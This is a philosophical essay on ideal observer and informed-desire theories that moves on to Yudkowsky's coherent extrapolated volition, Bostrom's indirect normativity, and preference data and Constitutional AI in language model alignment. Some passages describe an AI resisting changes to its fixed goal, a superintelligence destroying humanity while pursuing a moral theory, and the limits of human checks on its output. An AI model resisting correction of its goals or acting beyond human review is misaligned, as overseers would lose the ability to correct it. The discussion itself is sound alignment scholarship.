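Firth considered adding love and compassion to the observer's traits, but decided that they are useful to a judge only because they are closely related to knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. Campbell points out that a vindictive observer who could imagine other people's pain might only learn better ways to hurt them. Campbell would make the observer benevolent, caring impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. Firth could reply that a normal human being is not vindictive towards everyone, but he would then be relying on ordinary human feeling where he had meant to rely on knowledge and disinterestedness.

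### Firth's observer and Rawls's judge

Rawls had published his account of the competent judge a year earlier. The two lists contain mostly the same traits, but the degree required of each is very different.

| | Rawls's competent judge (1951) | Firth's ideal observer (1952) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Knows what an average intelligent adult knows, and the facts of the case | Knows every non-ethical fact |
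| Imagination | Can work out what an interest means to the people who have it | Pictures everything as vividly as if perceiving it |
| Personal interests | Has them, but gives other people's interests the same care | Has no interest in any particular person |
| Emotion and bias | Knows about personal leanings and tries to allow for them | Has no emotions towards particular people |
| Consistency | Not a trait of the judge, though verdicts must be stable to count | Always reacts to the same act in the same way |
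| Other traits | Normal intelligence and an open mind | Normal human psychology |
| Use of the verdict | Evidence of what is right | Makes the act right or wrong |
| Can anyone consult them? | Yes | No |

Rawls asked only for a sufficient degree of each trait. Firth set his main traits at or near their maximum, and he accepted that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe thinks Firth goes too far, because it is unclear how we could know such a being's reactions or why those reactions should bind us.

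Rawls's and Firth's accounts do not compete directly. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls denied that his principles analysed the meaning of ethical words or described what people intend to assert when they use them. Firth did offer an analysis of what ethical words mean. Someone could therefore accept Firth's definition of "wrong" and still rely on Rawls's judges to find out which acts are wrong.

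Unlike Rawls's judge, Firth's observer cannot make a mistake. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, records the objection that we can coherently suppose that an ideal observer is wrong. Some defenders reply that the observer is God, and that it only seems possible for God to approve of a wrong act, just as it may seem possible for water to exist without H2O.

Taliaferro also describes a milder theory, on which the traits define only the viewpoint from which people should ask moral questions. He supports it by pointing out that it would be odd to condemn an act while believing you would approve of it if you were impartial and better informed. But someone who uses good judges only as evidence can explain this oddity equally well. It is also odd to trust a bathroom scale while believing a more accurate one would give a different reading, even though no scale determines what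 anyone weighs.

Since nobody can consult Firth's observer, we have to predict its reactions. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, writing about Hume, objected that we cannot, because the observer would take account of subtle, long-term effects that no human knows about. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replied that we can predict a reaction without sharing the viewpoint, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. The theory also lets people deliberate by whatever methods work, such as talking to others who may notice biases they cannot see in themselves, without having to imagine being omniscient.

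Kawall also considers whether the observer might respond to some bizarre fact, such as the weather on a planet orbiting Alpha Centauri. He thinks this unlikely, because admirable people do not respond to such facts. His example is Dorothy Day, who helped found a Catholic movement for the poor and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933. He expects a virtuous ideal observer to approve of projects like hers.

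This is a reasonable reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it brings back the problem of choosing real judges. We regard Day as an exemplar partly because we already approve of what she did. Rawls refused to define competence by a person's verdicts to avoid this kind of circle. If a slaveholder named a different exemplar, we would have to compare the two people's knowledge, sympathy and biases, as Rawls proposed, because we could not settle the dispute by watching how the ideal observer reacts.

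### Ideal advisers

An impartial observer may be the wrong authority on what is good for a particular person, because that seems to depend on what the person is like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) discusses theories on which a person's own desires make things good for her. Her actual desires are a poor guide. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though he would love it. Most of these theories therefore appeal to what people would want if they were informed about their options. Sobel traces the idea partly to John Stuart Mill, who relied on the preferences of people fully acquainted with both options being compared.

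An ideal adviser is an improved version of a particular person. Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Michael Smith each used something like an ideal adviser, but to explain different things.

| Philosopher | Whose response counts | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | The person, after vivid and repeated exposure to the facts | Which desires are rational, and so what is good |
| Railton | A fully informed version of the person, advising the actual one | What is good for that person |
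| Lewis | Ourselves, once we have imagined the thing as fully as possible | What is valuable |
| Michael Smith | A fully rational version of the person, advising the actual one | What the person has reason to do |

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational, however strange other people find it, if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at times when they could affect the desire, and nobody praises, scolds or rewards him for the result. Suppose a man wants to be a surgeon only because his father sneered at every other job. He pictures the night shifts, the years of training and the people who enjoy other work. If the desire fades, Brandt would call it irrational. Brandt required only information available at the time, so a real person could at least begin the process.

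A fully informed version of a person may want things for herself that would not suit the actual person. If she knows every street, for example, she has no use for a map, but her actual self may be lost and need one. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him.

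*Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) presents Lewis's account of value in general. On his account, to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wants to be rid of the craving does not value smoking. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Sobel reports that Lewis supported this account by appealing to how people justify their views about value. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they often try to imagine it more fully, and assume that this improves their judgment.

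In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of herself would want her to do in her actual circumstances. This version has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires fit together much as people in reflective equilibrium make their judgments fit. Smith later borrowed an example from Gary Watson about a squash player who is furious after losing badly. A fully rational player would be calm enough to walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player might hit his opponent if he got close, so his rational self would want him to leave the court.

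A person's reasons can include more than her own good. A fully informed woman might want to give a kidney to a stranger. On an account like Smith's, that desire may give her a reason to donate, but it does not make the operation good for *her*. Theories of a person's good therefore have to specify which informed desires count toward it, and Sobel notes that this has proved difficult.

### Too many lives for one mind

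Several critics doubt that anyone could be informed in the way these theories require. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same fact can be represented in many ways, with different effects on what a person wants. The would-be surgeon might watch a film of a night shift, read the accident statistics or hear a tired surgeon describe her week. Brandt asked for the facts to be represented with ideal vividness, but there may be no single ideal way to represent them.

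In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how an adviser could learn what every life open to her would be like. If she lives them one after another, her earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example was an Amish woman who does not know what the outside world offers. An adviser who has already lived as a city lawyer cannot experience the Amish life as this woman does.

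Suppose instead that the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, so that she comes to each one fresh, and recovers all the memories at the end. She must then compare the memories of people who cared about very different things, and Sobel doubted that her preferences would deserve any authority after the shock of recovering them.

If anything carries over from one life to the next, the order of the lives matters too. Five careers can come in 120 different orders. If each order left the adviser with different preferences, there would be 120 possible advisers, all fully informed, and no obvious reason to prefer one of them. This is a realistic worry, because philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases changed when they read just two cases in a different order. A defender could count only the preferences that the adviser would have whatever the order. That avoids an arbitrary choice but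 may leave many comparisons between lives without an answer.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people always understand experiences from a particular psychological perspective. A shy person and a sociable one experience the same party differently, and nobody can be both at once. An adviser who keeps my character may therefore be unable to appreciate some of the lives I could lead, and one who can appreciate them all may have lost too much of my character to be an improved version of me.

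Campbell replies that an observer can know how much an experience adds to someone's welfare without imagining the experience. A friend of his who hates beetroot chips sometimes buys them for Campbell, because he cares about Campbell and knows he likes them. The friend can do this without ever having imagined enjoying them. This is a good reply for Campbell's impartial observer, who can treat facts about people's welfare as part of the information, but it does not help Railton. Railton's adviser cannot first find out what is good for Lonnie, because the adviser's own wants are meant to determine that.

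Railton could instead require less information. To advise someone about eating pineapple, an adviser should know how it tastes to him, whether he is allergic to it and what else there is to eat, but she does not need to have lived as a monk. This works well for small choices but less well for comparing whole lives, because knowing what one life is like may make it impossible to experience another as it would normally be. We would also have to explain why the adviser gets only some of the information, since one more fact might have reversed her preference.

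### Advice from a stranger

Even if full information is possible, it may change an adviser so much that her wishes stop mattering to the person she advises. Suppose a cheerful wedding photographer learns everything and, as a result, finds weddings tedious. The informed photographer's boredom gives her actual self no reason to change jobs. Railton's version answers this worry because the informed photographer considers what someone with her old tastes and limits should want, rather than choosing a life for herself.

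But this assumes that the adviser still cares about her ordinary self, and information does not guarantee that. Sobel suggested in 1994 that an adviser might see her ordinary self's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and might think that self better off dead. If we require her to care about her ordinary self's good, she needs some idea of what that good is, but the theory was supposed to define it by what she wants.

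Defenders can point out that people often accept this kind of authority. Lonnie would presumably thank anyone who told him he was dehydrated, because he wants to feel better and the information helps him do that. This supports small improvements that the person would welcome by his own standards. It gives less support to an adviser who has lived hundreds of lives and no longer shares his aims. Despite his earlier objections, Sobel has defended the appeal to informed desires against David Enoch, who thinks defenders of such theories have no good reason to idealise.

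### When ideal observers disagree

Firth defined an act as right if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong if every ideal observer would disapprove. If one would approve and another would disapprove, the act is neither right nor wrong in his sense.

Firth's list of traits does not obviously prevent this. Two normal people with the same information and no favourites may still disagree about how much saving years of life matters compared with giving everyone an equal chance. Carla and Farid disagreed in this way about the hospital bed, and it is not clear that they would agree if they learned more facts.

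Thomas Carson allowed in 1984 that ideal observers might disagree. As Ben-Moshe reports, Carson thought that if they agreed on only some moral questions, only those questions would have objectively correct answers. Taliaferro argued in 1988 that there is no reason to suppose that ideal observers would disagree. Carson's position seems safer, because nobody has shown that ignorance and partiality cause all moral disagreement, though they cause a great deal of it.

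Campbell gives his observers the simplest psychology that benevolence, rationality and proper information require, so they have much less to disagree about. But this produces a form of utilitarianism, and he accepts that it implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are very good. Many people who reject that conclusion will think his observer lacks something a good judge should have. Agreement among such observers is no evidence for utilitarianism, since Campbell chose the traits that make them agree.

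Lewis left open whether everyone would come to value the same things, so on his account something might be a value for one group of people but not for another. Michael Smith denied that reasons could vary in this way. He held that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances, and that if they would not, nobody has reasons of the kind he was describing. In support, he pointed to old disputes, such as those over slavery and women's rights, in which moral argument helped produce wide agreement.

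That history gives his claim some support, but wars, laws and economic change also contributed to the agreement, and it is hard to tell how much argument contributed. People may also have different sets of coherent desires, just as the members of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated community reached different equilibria. Smith could reply that the simulated members were not fully rational. But then full rationality must require more than coherent views, and he has to say what else it requires without simply stipulating that people have the right desires.

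## Extrapolating what humanity would value

Nobody can consult Firth's ideal observer, but this does little practical harm because nobody has to act on what it approves of. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an idealisation for a machine to carry out. He said that anyone who managed to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and control its aims should have it work out what everyone alive would want if they knew more and had developed further, and then act on the wishes that agree.

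### Why not write the principles down?

Yudkowsky thought the obvious alternative, giving the AI a list of moral principles, would fail even if the principles were good. People rely on many shared human motives to understand a moral principle, and a machine has none of these unless somebody puts them there. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. A list of ten principles also omits everything else people care about, so an AI that correctly followed a principle of keeping everyone safe might take away their liberty.

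The principles may also be bad. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, so its makers' mistakes could last forever. Yudkowsky suspected that people in his time were committing some wrong as serious as slavery without noticing. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

Yudkowsky imagined that al-Qaeda programmers were building the AI, and that they sincerely wanted to do right and knew they might be mistaken. They would reject advice to adopt his values, just as he would reject advice to implement the Quran, so he looked for advice that each side could both give and accept. He thought each would tell the other to distrust its present convictions and ask what everyone in the world would want if they knew more. The two sides could agree on this procedure even if the programmers expected everyone to end up Muslim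 and Yudkowsky did not.

Rawls had a similar reason for refusing to define competent judges by their verdicts. But Yudkowsky did not want to select judges. He thought that if programmers had the AI use their own criteria of wisdom and kindness to choose which people to follow, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". And if even the wisest people are not wise enough, the AI would have to extrapolate their wishes too, so it might as well extrapolate everyone's.

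### What the extrapolation changes

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is to take box A but his *volition* is to have box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. An AI that acts on people's volitions needs a procedure for getting from what they want now to what they would want, and Yudkowsky described four changes it should make.

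First, people know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. They also think faster, which Yudkowsky took to include thinking better. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a simpler way after thinking for another week.

The third change makes people, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts others and somebody must stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he really hates Steve and made up this justification. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope would grow over the years, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore did not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

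The fourth change is that people have "grown up farther together". People improve partly through other people's arguments and example, so the AI has to model how they would influence one another rather than predict what each would become alone. It may leave out influences they would rather not have, such as trashy television.

Two further clauses let people's wishes govern the procedure itself. The AI leaves out any desire a person would not want counted, and it can rewrite the procedure if people would want a different one.

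Yudkowsky imagined the AI building a detailed model of each person's mind, adding knowledge to it, and predicting what the person would think after a year of reflection or fifty years of growth. The AI could not predict individuals exactly, but it might predict whole populations more accurately. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would come to agree with some proposal.

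The third change accounts for most of the moral improvement. More knowledge and faster thinking might only help Fred to kill Steve without getting caught. The AI rejects the killing because Fred already has an ideal that condemns it. Firth, by contrast, gave every ideal observer the same disinterestedness, whatever the person consulting the theory was like. Yudkowsky wanted each person's improvement to start from that person's own ideals, so someone with worse ideals than Fred's may not improve in the same direction.

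### Wishes that agree, scatter or conflict

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far the AI should rely on an extrapolated wish. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can only predict a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would complain about not getting the banana but would not want it once you had it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. The distance is short for box B, because Fred would agree at once. At medium distance he might need years of education before he accepted the wish, and at long distance he could not understand it at all.

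People's wishes *cohere* if many of them strongly agree, their wishes have little spread or muddle, and few others strongly object. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI might favour a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity over a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gave no formula, but if the AI multiplied numbers by strength, the minority would have to care more than six times as much to prevail.

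Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When the AI cannot predict what humanity will choose, it should leave the options open. If the whole result is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down.

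Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, but he saw reasons to expect agreement. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes, which more knowledge would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

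This is a reason to expect hostile wishes to lose, but not to expect benevolent people to agree about much. In the dispute between Carla and Farid over the hospital bed, the AI might find strong agreement that the hospital should fill the bed but none about who should get it.

Two days after drafting the text, he also changed his mind about what the procedure was for. He had first described a system that would look after the world. He now wanted it only as a starting point, which would use people's extrapolated wishes to decide what should replace it. The replacement might be a constitution, a better procedure or no AI at all. So he no longer wanted the first version to require compromise about the rules themselves, because people who had to compromise on how to change the rules might never escape a bad rule.

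### Later qualifications

Yudkowsky restated the proposal some years later in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He now presented it as the ideal aim for an extremely advanced AI, and only for developers who were very confident that they could give an AI a complicated goal. In his view, their first such system should carry out a limited task instead. Even the phrase "know more" is hard to define for a machine without relying on human values.

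He also said that if people's extrapolated wishes differ about pizza toppings, the AI should leave pizza toppings alone. But if the procedure found no agreement even that a machine should not kill everyone, he would conclude that the developers had defined extrapolation badly. He was thus prepared to test the procedure against a conviction he already held, as Rawls tested principles. This is sensible, but it means that the extrapolation has to match some of people's actual judgments.

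The AI would extrapolate the values of every living human. Arbital gives several reasons for not including other mammals, among them that people's extrapolated selves will care about animals if they ought to, whereas extrapolated animals might want something dreadful. Yudkowsky saw that the AI's developers could use the same argument to leave out everyone but themselves. His answer was partly about fairness and partly political. Other people can object to the project, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that they might all accept.

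A reader's comment on the page disputes this. Someone might instead give weight to future people, to everyone who has ever lived, or to each person in proportion to their present influence. None of these is clearly the natural choice. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so they are unlikely to win those people's cooperation. This is a strong objection to the political argument, but it doesn't affect the argument from fairness.

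### Aiming at what is right

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed Yudkowsky's proposal as an example of *indirect normativity*, in which an AI's makers specify a way of finding the values it should have instead of stating them directly. In a passage quoted in a 2020 summary of the book, Bostrom presented this as a way to deal with the possibility that we don't know what we truly want or what is in our interest.

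The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already described a more formal version in a 2012 blog post. His AI would pursue whatever goal a particular person would write down after deliberating for a very long time in a simulated environment with practically unlimited computing power. Nobody could run the simulation, so the AI would have to reason about its outcome. The person revises her views through her own reflection, which makes the process look more like reflective equilibrium than like a set of improvements to her mind.

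Bostrom also considered telling the AI to find out what is morally right and do it. This would treat the AI's conclusion as evidence about a correct answer that its makers hoped it could find. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) discusses a danger Bostrom saw in this. Suppose the AI discovers that an act is right only if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then convert the whole accessible universe into the material that produces pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are not that material, so everyone would die. Asking the AI only to avoid wrongdoing would not help, because on this theory every act except the best one is wrong.

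Bostrom would have preferred to keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and let the AI fill the other hundred billion galaxies with pleasure. Because so many galaxies would still be converted, he thought this choice was consistent with giving morality great weight. Häggström shared the preference but disagreed with this reasoning. The choice affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean that 10²⁴ beings live well instead of 10⁴⁵ beings living even better. He suggested that pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive.

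If the theory is true, Häggström seems to be right, because the good done elsewhere does not make the loss in our galaxy any smaller. Bostrom's choice is easier to defend for someone unsure that the theory is true, since giving up one galaxy is a small sacrifice to guard against a mistake. Ross would have gone further and treated people's conviction that the AI should not kill them all as evidence that the theory is false.

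The AI would also need a method for finding out what is right. A participant in a reading group on the book, commenting under Katja Grace (2015), *Superintelligence 24*, worried that a machine without our evolutionary history would have no moral intuitions to start from. If its makers supply human judgments, they have to decide which ones to use. Rawls's filter was meant to solve that problem.

Grace asked the group when a laboratory should choose moral rightness over extrapolated wishes. One reply was that it should do so if it had evidence that our wishes, even after extrapolation, would lead to unacceptable suffering. But judging suffering unacceptable requires a standard. Yudkowsky had argued that the standard must come from a human mind, and that the extrapolation should already take it into account. This answers people who think humanity in general is bad, because the AI also extrapolates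 their disapproval, but not someone who expects most other people to want the suffering.

### Selecting verdicts or replacing them

Rawls wanted evidence for principles, and Yudkowsky wanted instructions for a machine, so the two procedures differ in almost every respect.

| | Rawls's filter | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Moral judgments | Wishes of every kind, including moral ones |
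| Whose | Competent judges (1951), or the reader and the author (1971) | Everyone alive |
| What happens to the input | The theorist keeps some judgments and sets others aside | The AI works out what each person would want after learning and maturing |
| Distance from the actual person | None, because someone actually made each judgment | Anything from a corrected guess to a wish the person could not understand |
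| Role of agreement | Needed for a judgment to count in 1951, but not in 1971 | Decides which wishes the AI acts on |
| Output | Principles, after further reflection | Actions, or a new procedure |
| Who can check the result | Anyone who can question the judges and apply the principles | Perhaps one appointed person, who can only say yes or no |

The filter only discards some of people's actual verdicts, whereas extrapolation replaces their verdicts with ones that nobody has given. This is a great advantage in a slave society where no verdict against slavery passes the filter, because an AI might still predict that slaveholders would condemn slavery if they understood their slaves' lives and became the people they hoped to be.

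The disadvantage is that people have much less opportunity to question the result. Farid thinks the hospital should draw lots for the bed, and anyone who doubts his verdict can ask him why. Suppose an AI predicts that after fifty years of growth he would give the bed to the younger patient. Extrapolation would use that predicted verdict, whereas the filter would use the one he has given. If Farid protests that he has heard the arguments and still disagrees, this does not show that the prediction is wrong, because it is about what he would think after he had changed.

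Yudkowsky would have let the protest settle the matter between human beings. He thought people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they predict badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives. He expected a well-designed AI to have neither fault. People could test its short-range predictions, for example by opening Fred's boxes. But they would have to educate Farid for fifty years to test a prediction about him in fifty years' time, and if he then agreed, they might wonder whether the education had simply persuaded him.

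Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. He doubted that the judge's reaction would be reliable. Someone from 1800 would have been shocked by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. A good future would therefore probably contain something that horrifies us. On Arbital he added that any check tempts people to overrule results they dislike. If the ancient Greeks had checked the result before the AI acted on it, they might have rejected a future without glorious deaths in battle. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* also uses the Greeks as an example when it discusses how people who know they may be wrong could avoid dooming later generations.

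Extrapolation differs less from Rawls's method once reflection begins, because people using reflective equilibrium also give up some of their initial judgments. But they revise those judgments themselves, know which argument led them to do so, and can change their minds again.

### A cruel but sincere person

Suppose a man called Victor has believed for thirty years that the police should whip beggars. He is calm and certain, and he has nothing to gain from it.

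His judgment passes Rawls's 1971 filter, as Gregor's judgment about random killing does. If he understands beggars' lives and has carefully considered their interests, Rawls's 1951 conditions exclude his judgment only when other competent judges disagree. It therefore counts as evidence in a town where most competent judges share his view.

The effect of extrapolation on Victor depends on why he is cruel. He may think that all beggars are secretly rich, in which case he would change his mind if he knew more. He may hate beggars because one of them robbed him, and be ashamed of hating them. Then the AI would treat him as it treated Fred. But if he knows the facts and is proud of his severity, the four changes might not improve him, and he could still want the police to whip beggars. Growing up with other people might soften him, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

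The AI would then rely on other people's wishes to outweigh Victor's. This works if few people are like him. Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that 80 per cent of humanity might be selfish at heart. They might make a rule allowing anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to build in a safeguard, because programmers who adjusted the procedure to get the result they wanted would be deciding for everyone. He allowed them only to switch the procedure off and, if necessary, try a different starting point once or twice.

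On Arbital he later proposed a safeguard after all. The AI extrapolates what everyone would want, then uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to decide, yes or no, whether the result is acceptable. If the answer is no, the AI extrapolates again without any part of people's decision-making that would ignore the welfare of others if it had unlimited power. It then repeats the check and shuts down if the answer is still no.

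This brings back a filter like Rawls's requirement that judges care about every interest. The egoist complained that Rawls's definition excluded her from the start. Yudkowsky has a reply based on her own principles. If she thinks people may disregard others whenever they have the power, she can hardly object when the contributors use their power to disregard her. That seems a fair answer to her complaint, though it does not show that her view is false.

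A small cruel minority could also be dangerous, depending on how the AI combines people's wishes. Bostrom had suggested a method in which different moral views bargain like parties in a parliament. If they fail to agree, one of them, chosen at random, decides everything. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as the ordinary person's heaven is good, and that getting nothing counts as zero. Without a deal, the other 99 per cent can expect

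0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the cruel minority everything in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky concluded that developers must not use this starting point for the bargaining. He added that people of present-day intelligence probably should not try to implement coherent extrapolated volition, no matter how long they thought about it first.

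### Preference data and written principles

Developers of current AI systems mostly use judgments that people have actually given. In a common method, people mark the better of two answers from a language model, and the developers train the model to produce the kind of answers people prefer. Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that this process resembles Rawls's method. In his analogy, the raw text from which a model learns corresponds to people's unexamined moral reactions, and these preferences correspond to considered judgments.

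The resemblance is weaker than this suggests. Someone who compares answers is usually calm and has no stake in which one wins, although she gains by working quickly if she is paid by the task. But she sees only a request and two replies, and cannot question the person who made the request or anyone else it affects. If she records only which answer is better, nobody can tell whether she was confident or guessing. Many of her choices are not moral judgments, since she may just prefer the clearer explanation. Brophy himself says this material is often unrefined and grants that developers usually want acceptable behaviour rather than justified moral beliefs.

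The data also fall short of two of Rawls's 1951 conditions, that competent judges agree and that they do not derive their verdicts from a principle. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi 2026) draws on work by Buyl and colleagues, who compared people's choices with the principles they were supposed to follow, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. In some cases every relevant principle favoured the same answer, though people sometimes disagreed even then. In many others the principles conflicted or did not settle the matter, so people had to use their own discretion.

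A developer cannot use choices that people made by applying the principles as evidence for those principles. A person's choices are more informative when the principles conflict, because she has to decide for herself which matters more. But the record usually contains only the choice, and Razeghi points out that it may not show which principle she overrode or why.

Developers could collect these data in a way that meets more of Rawls's conditions. They could ask people how sure they are and what their reasons are, and show them some of the same cases again a month later. They could also let people answer some questions before reading any principles.

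Other developers begin with written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles using sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A model criticises and revises its own answers using the list, and the developers train it further on the answers that an AI judge prefers. Brophy's main complaint in 2025 was that only the answers could change during this process, whereas reflective equilibrium also allows principles to be revised. Developers can still revise the list themselves, and Brophy agrees that they, not the model, do any real moral reflection. He wants them to revise it regularly and consult a wider range of people.

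In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) treats people's preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave, but not as the final standard. A preference may rest on misinformation or depend on how a question is worded, and majority support does not make a discriminatory policy just. Lecture notes from Stanford mention another alternative, holding an AI to standards that suit its social role and are negotiated among the people it affects.

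Neuman also asks whether a language model could be a kind of impartial judge. People in Rawls's original position do not know their own class or race, whereas a language model has neither and has learned from the writings of people with many identities. Neuman calls this possible standpoint a "view from everywhere".

Such a model easily passes Rawls's tests for self-interest, since a tax rise costs it nothing. Whether it has sympathetic knowledge is more doubtful, because its knowledge of hunger, for example, comes only from text. Even a model trained on everybody's writing may not be impartial, because some groups have written far more than others and the model may simply average what they wrote. If it were trained only on the writings of a slave society, it would have learned from masters and perhaps a few slaves, and its average verdict would probably favour the masters. Neuman warns that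 the developers' training may also teach a model to sound balanced.

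## How to choose the idealisation

Suppose a mother can spend her savings on piano lessons for her daughter or on vaccines for children she will never meet. Firth's ideal observer has no personal attachments, so it might well approve only of the vaccines. A better-informed version of the mother would still love her daughter and might choose the lessons. Yudkowsky's procedure is based on what she would want if she were more like the person she wishes to be, so the result may depend on whether she wishes she were more devoted to her family or more generous to strangers.

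Each imagined judge improves on the actual mother in some way, yet they may disagree. Philosophers who hold that one judge's verdict settles what she ought to do have to explain why they chose that judge. They can't give the obvious explanation, that this judge is the most likely to be right, because on this kind of theory the judge's verdict is what makes an answer right.

### Why charge the watch?

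David Enoch turned this difficulty into a general objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel set out to answer. If you want to know the time, you have good reason to keep your watch charged and its mechanism clean, because it is then more likely to show the correct time. But this reason holds only if the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, Enoch wrote, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", so maintaining the watch would not make it more accurate.

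Enoch thought the same applies to people's responses. If facts about what is good are independent of us, we should prefer calm and informed judges because they are more likely to discover those facts, but this reason disappears if our responses create the facts. Philosophers who say that a person's desires make things good for her have an obvious reason to start from the desires she actually has. But those desires give absurd results, such as that drinking petrol is good for someone who wants to drink it because she thinks it is gin. Informed desires give better results, but Enoch argued that the only good reasons for preferring them assume that some things are already good for her.

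Enoch considered other defences. One is that informed desires give the right results. He granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that philosophers could construct many theories to fit the same results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another is Lewis's observation that people who are unsure whether something is good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answered that they do this because they believe they are discovering a value that is already there.

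Sobel replied that there is a simple reason to idealise, which does not assume any independent facts about what is good. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best can clear her palate between flavours, taste them all when she is equally hungry, and vary the order in case her toothpaste spoils the first one. These precautions make sense even if nothing but her own liking determines which flavour is her favourite, because they help her find out what each flavour tastes like, not which one she ought to like. Information about careers or marriages likewise helps her find out what each would be like. Sobel thinks that if someone wants a thing only because she misunderstands it, then in a sense she does not really want *that thing*.

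Sobel also denied that theories basing a person's good on her desires have to start from her actual desires. Enoch had argued that the motive for these theories is to connect a person's good with the person as she actually is. Sobel pointed out that people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, visitors ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse the advice because it might produce a new desire. People do sometimes feel alienated from their actual desires.

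Enoch was not persuaded. He replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that philosophers who base moral truths on our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than counting them all. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles in such a theory. In his view, subjectivism does require idealising people's attitudes, but not in the way most philosophers suppose.

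Sobel's reason for privileging informed desires seems good, but it explains only why a judge should understand the options, not why she should be calm, impartial or kind. The mother may know exactly what the lessons and the vaccines would achieve and still not know whether to judge as a parent or as a stranger. In the tasting example, clearing her palate helps someone find out what she likes, but a year's training as a professional taster may change what she likes. Both give her a more accurate experience of the ice cream, but Sobel's reason doesn't settle whether her preferences after training should count for more than her earlier ones.

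Jurjako (2026) replies further to Enoch in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*. On Jurjako's theory, a fact is a reason for someone to act if she would be disposed to act on it when rational. He is willing to grant that people ordinarily think of reasons as independent of themselves, and to argue that they should revise this belief. Vision science gives some support to a similar revision about colours, which seem to belong to objects but may depend partly on our eyes and brains. Attila Tanyi objects that revising our view of colour changes little, whereas reasons that depend on us might lose their authority altogether. According to Sobel, Enoch had conceded that his arguments do not damage a theory that openly proposes a revision.

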